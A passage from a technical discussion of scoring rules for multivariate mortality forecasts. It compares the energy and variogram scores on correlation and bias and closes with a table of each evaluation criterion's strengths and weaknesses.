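The independent forecast's energy score is only 7% worse, although it ignores a perfect correlation. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, found this figure by simulation and derived it as an upper bound for two normally distributed quantities. When the true correlation was 0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.4, the difference was below 2%. A forecast with the right correlation but D's bias at both ages would have an energy score 12% worse. The energy score is strictly proper, so forecasting the true correlation gives the best expected score, but in a short record chance could easily hide a 2% difference.

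The variogram score separates the forecasts much more clearly than the energy score. If the true correlation is 0.8, a forecast that assumes independence has an expected variogram score about 2.4 times that of the correct forecast, whereas the expected energy scores differ by less than 4%. In tests on financial data, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) also found that the energy score generally discriminated less well than the alternatives. The variogram score with p = 0.5 identified the true model most consistently, while p = 2 sometimes separated the models strongly but was prone to picking the wrong one.

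However, a bias that is the same at every age cancels out of the gaps. A forecaster with D's bias at both ages and the right correlation has the same variogram score as one with no bias, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) found that the variogram score is also more sensitive to positive than to negative correlations, while the energy score is equally sensitive to both.

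The variogram score has a further problem with death rates. The log death rate is about −6.9 at age 40 and −1.6 at age 90, a gap of about 5.3, which is far larger than any likely forecast error. With p = 1, the expected gap is therefore 5.3 whatever the correlation between the two ages, and the score reduces to the squared error of the gap. Subtracting the last observed log rate at each age before scoring largely avoids this. The score remains proper because the forecaster knows those rates at the jump-off year.

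The final table matches each criterion with one case that shows its strength and one that shows its weakness, drawn from this example and the earlier evaluations.

| Criterion | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Australia: large life expectancy errors for the Cairns–Blake–Dowd model outside its intended ages | A, B and C tie at 0.80 |
| Coverage | Sixteen countries: Lee–Carter intervals too narrow at 65 and over in 14 of them | One-year life expectancy: 100% coverage from intervals extending 5.39 years either side |
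| PIT values | England and Wales: outcomes at age 65 repeatedly in the lower tail, a sign of the wrong trend | Flu seasons: flat histograms for both the informed and the uninformed forecaster |
| Interval score | One-year life expectancy: a clear difference between two methods with almost equal coverage gaps | Same limits but medians of 9.3 and 10.7: identical scores |
| Log score | C last, with 67% coverage | One extreme year in ten: the forecast with twice the correct width comes out ahead |
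| CRPS | The same extreme year: the forecast with the correct width stays ahead | C second, despite 67% coverage |
| Score of a derived quantity | Sum of two ages: 83% coverage for the independent forecast | Independent errors 41% too wide at each age: a perfect score for the sum |
| Energy score | D's bias at both ages: a score 12% worse | Correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.8: a score less than 2% worse |
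| Variogram score | Independence instead of a correlation of 0.8: a score 2.4 times as high | D's bias at both ages: no change |
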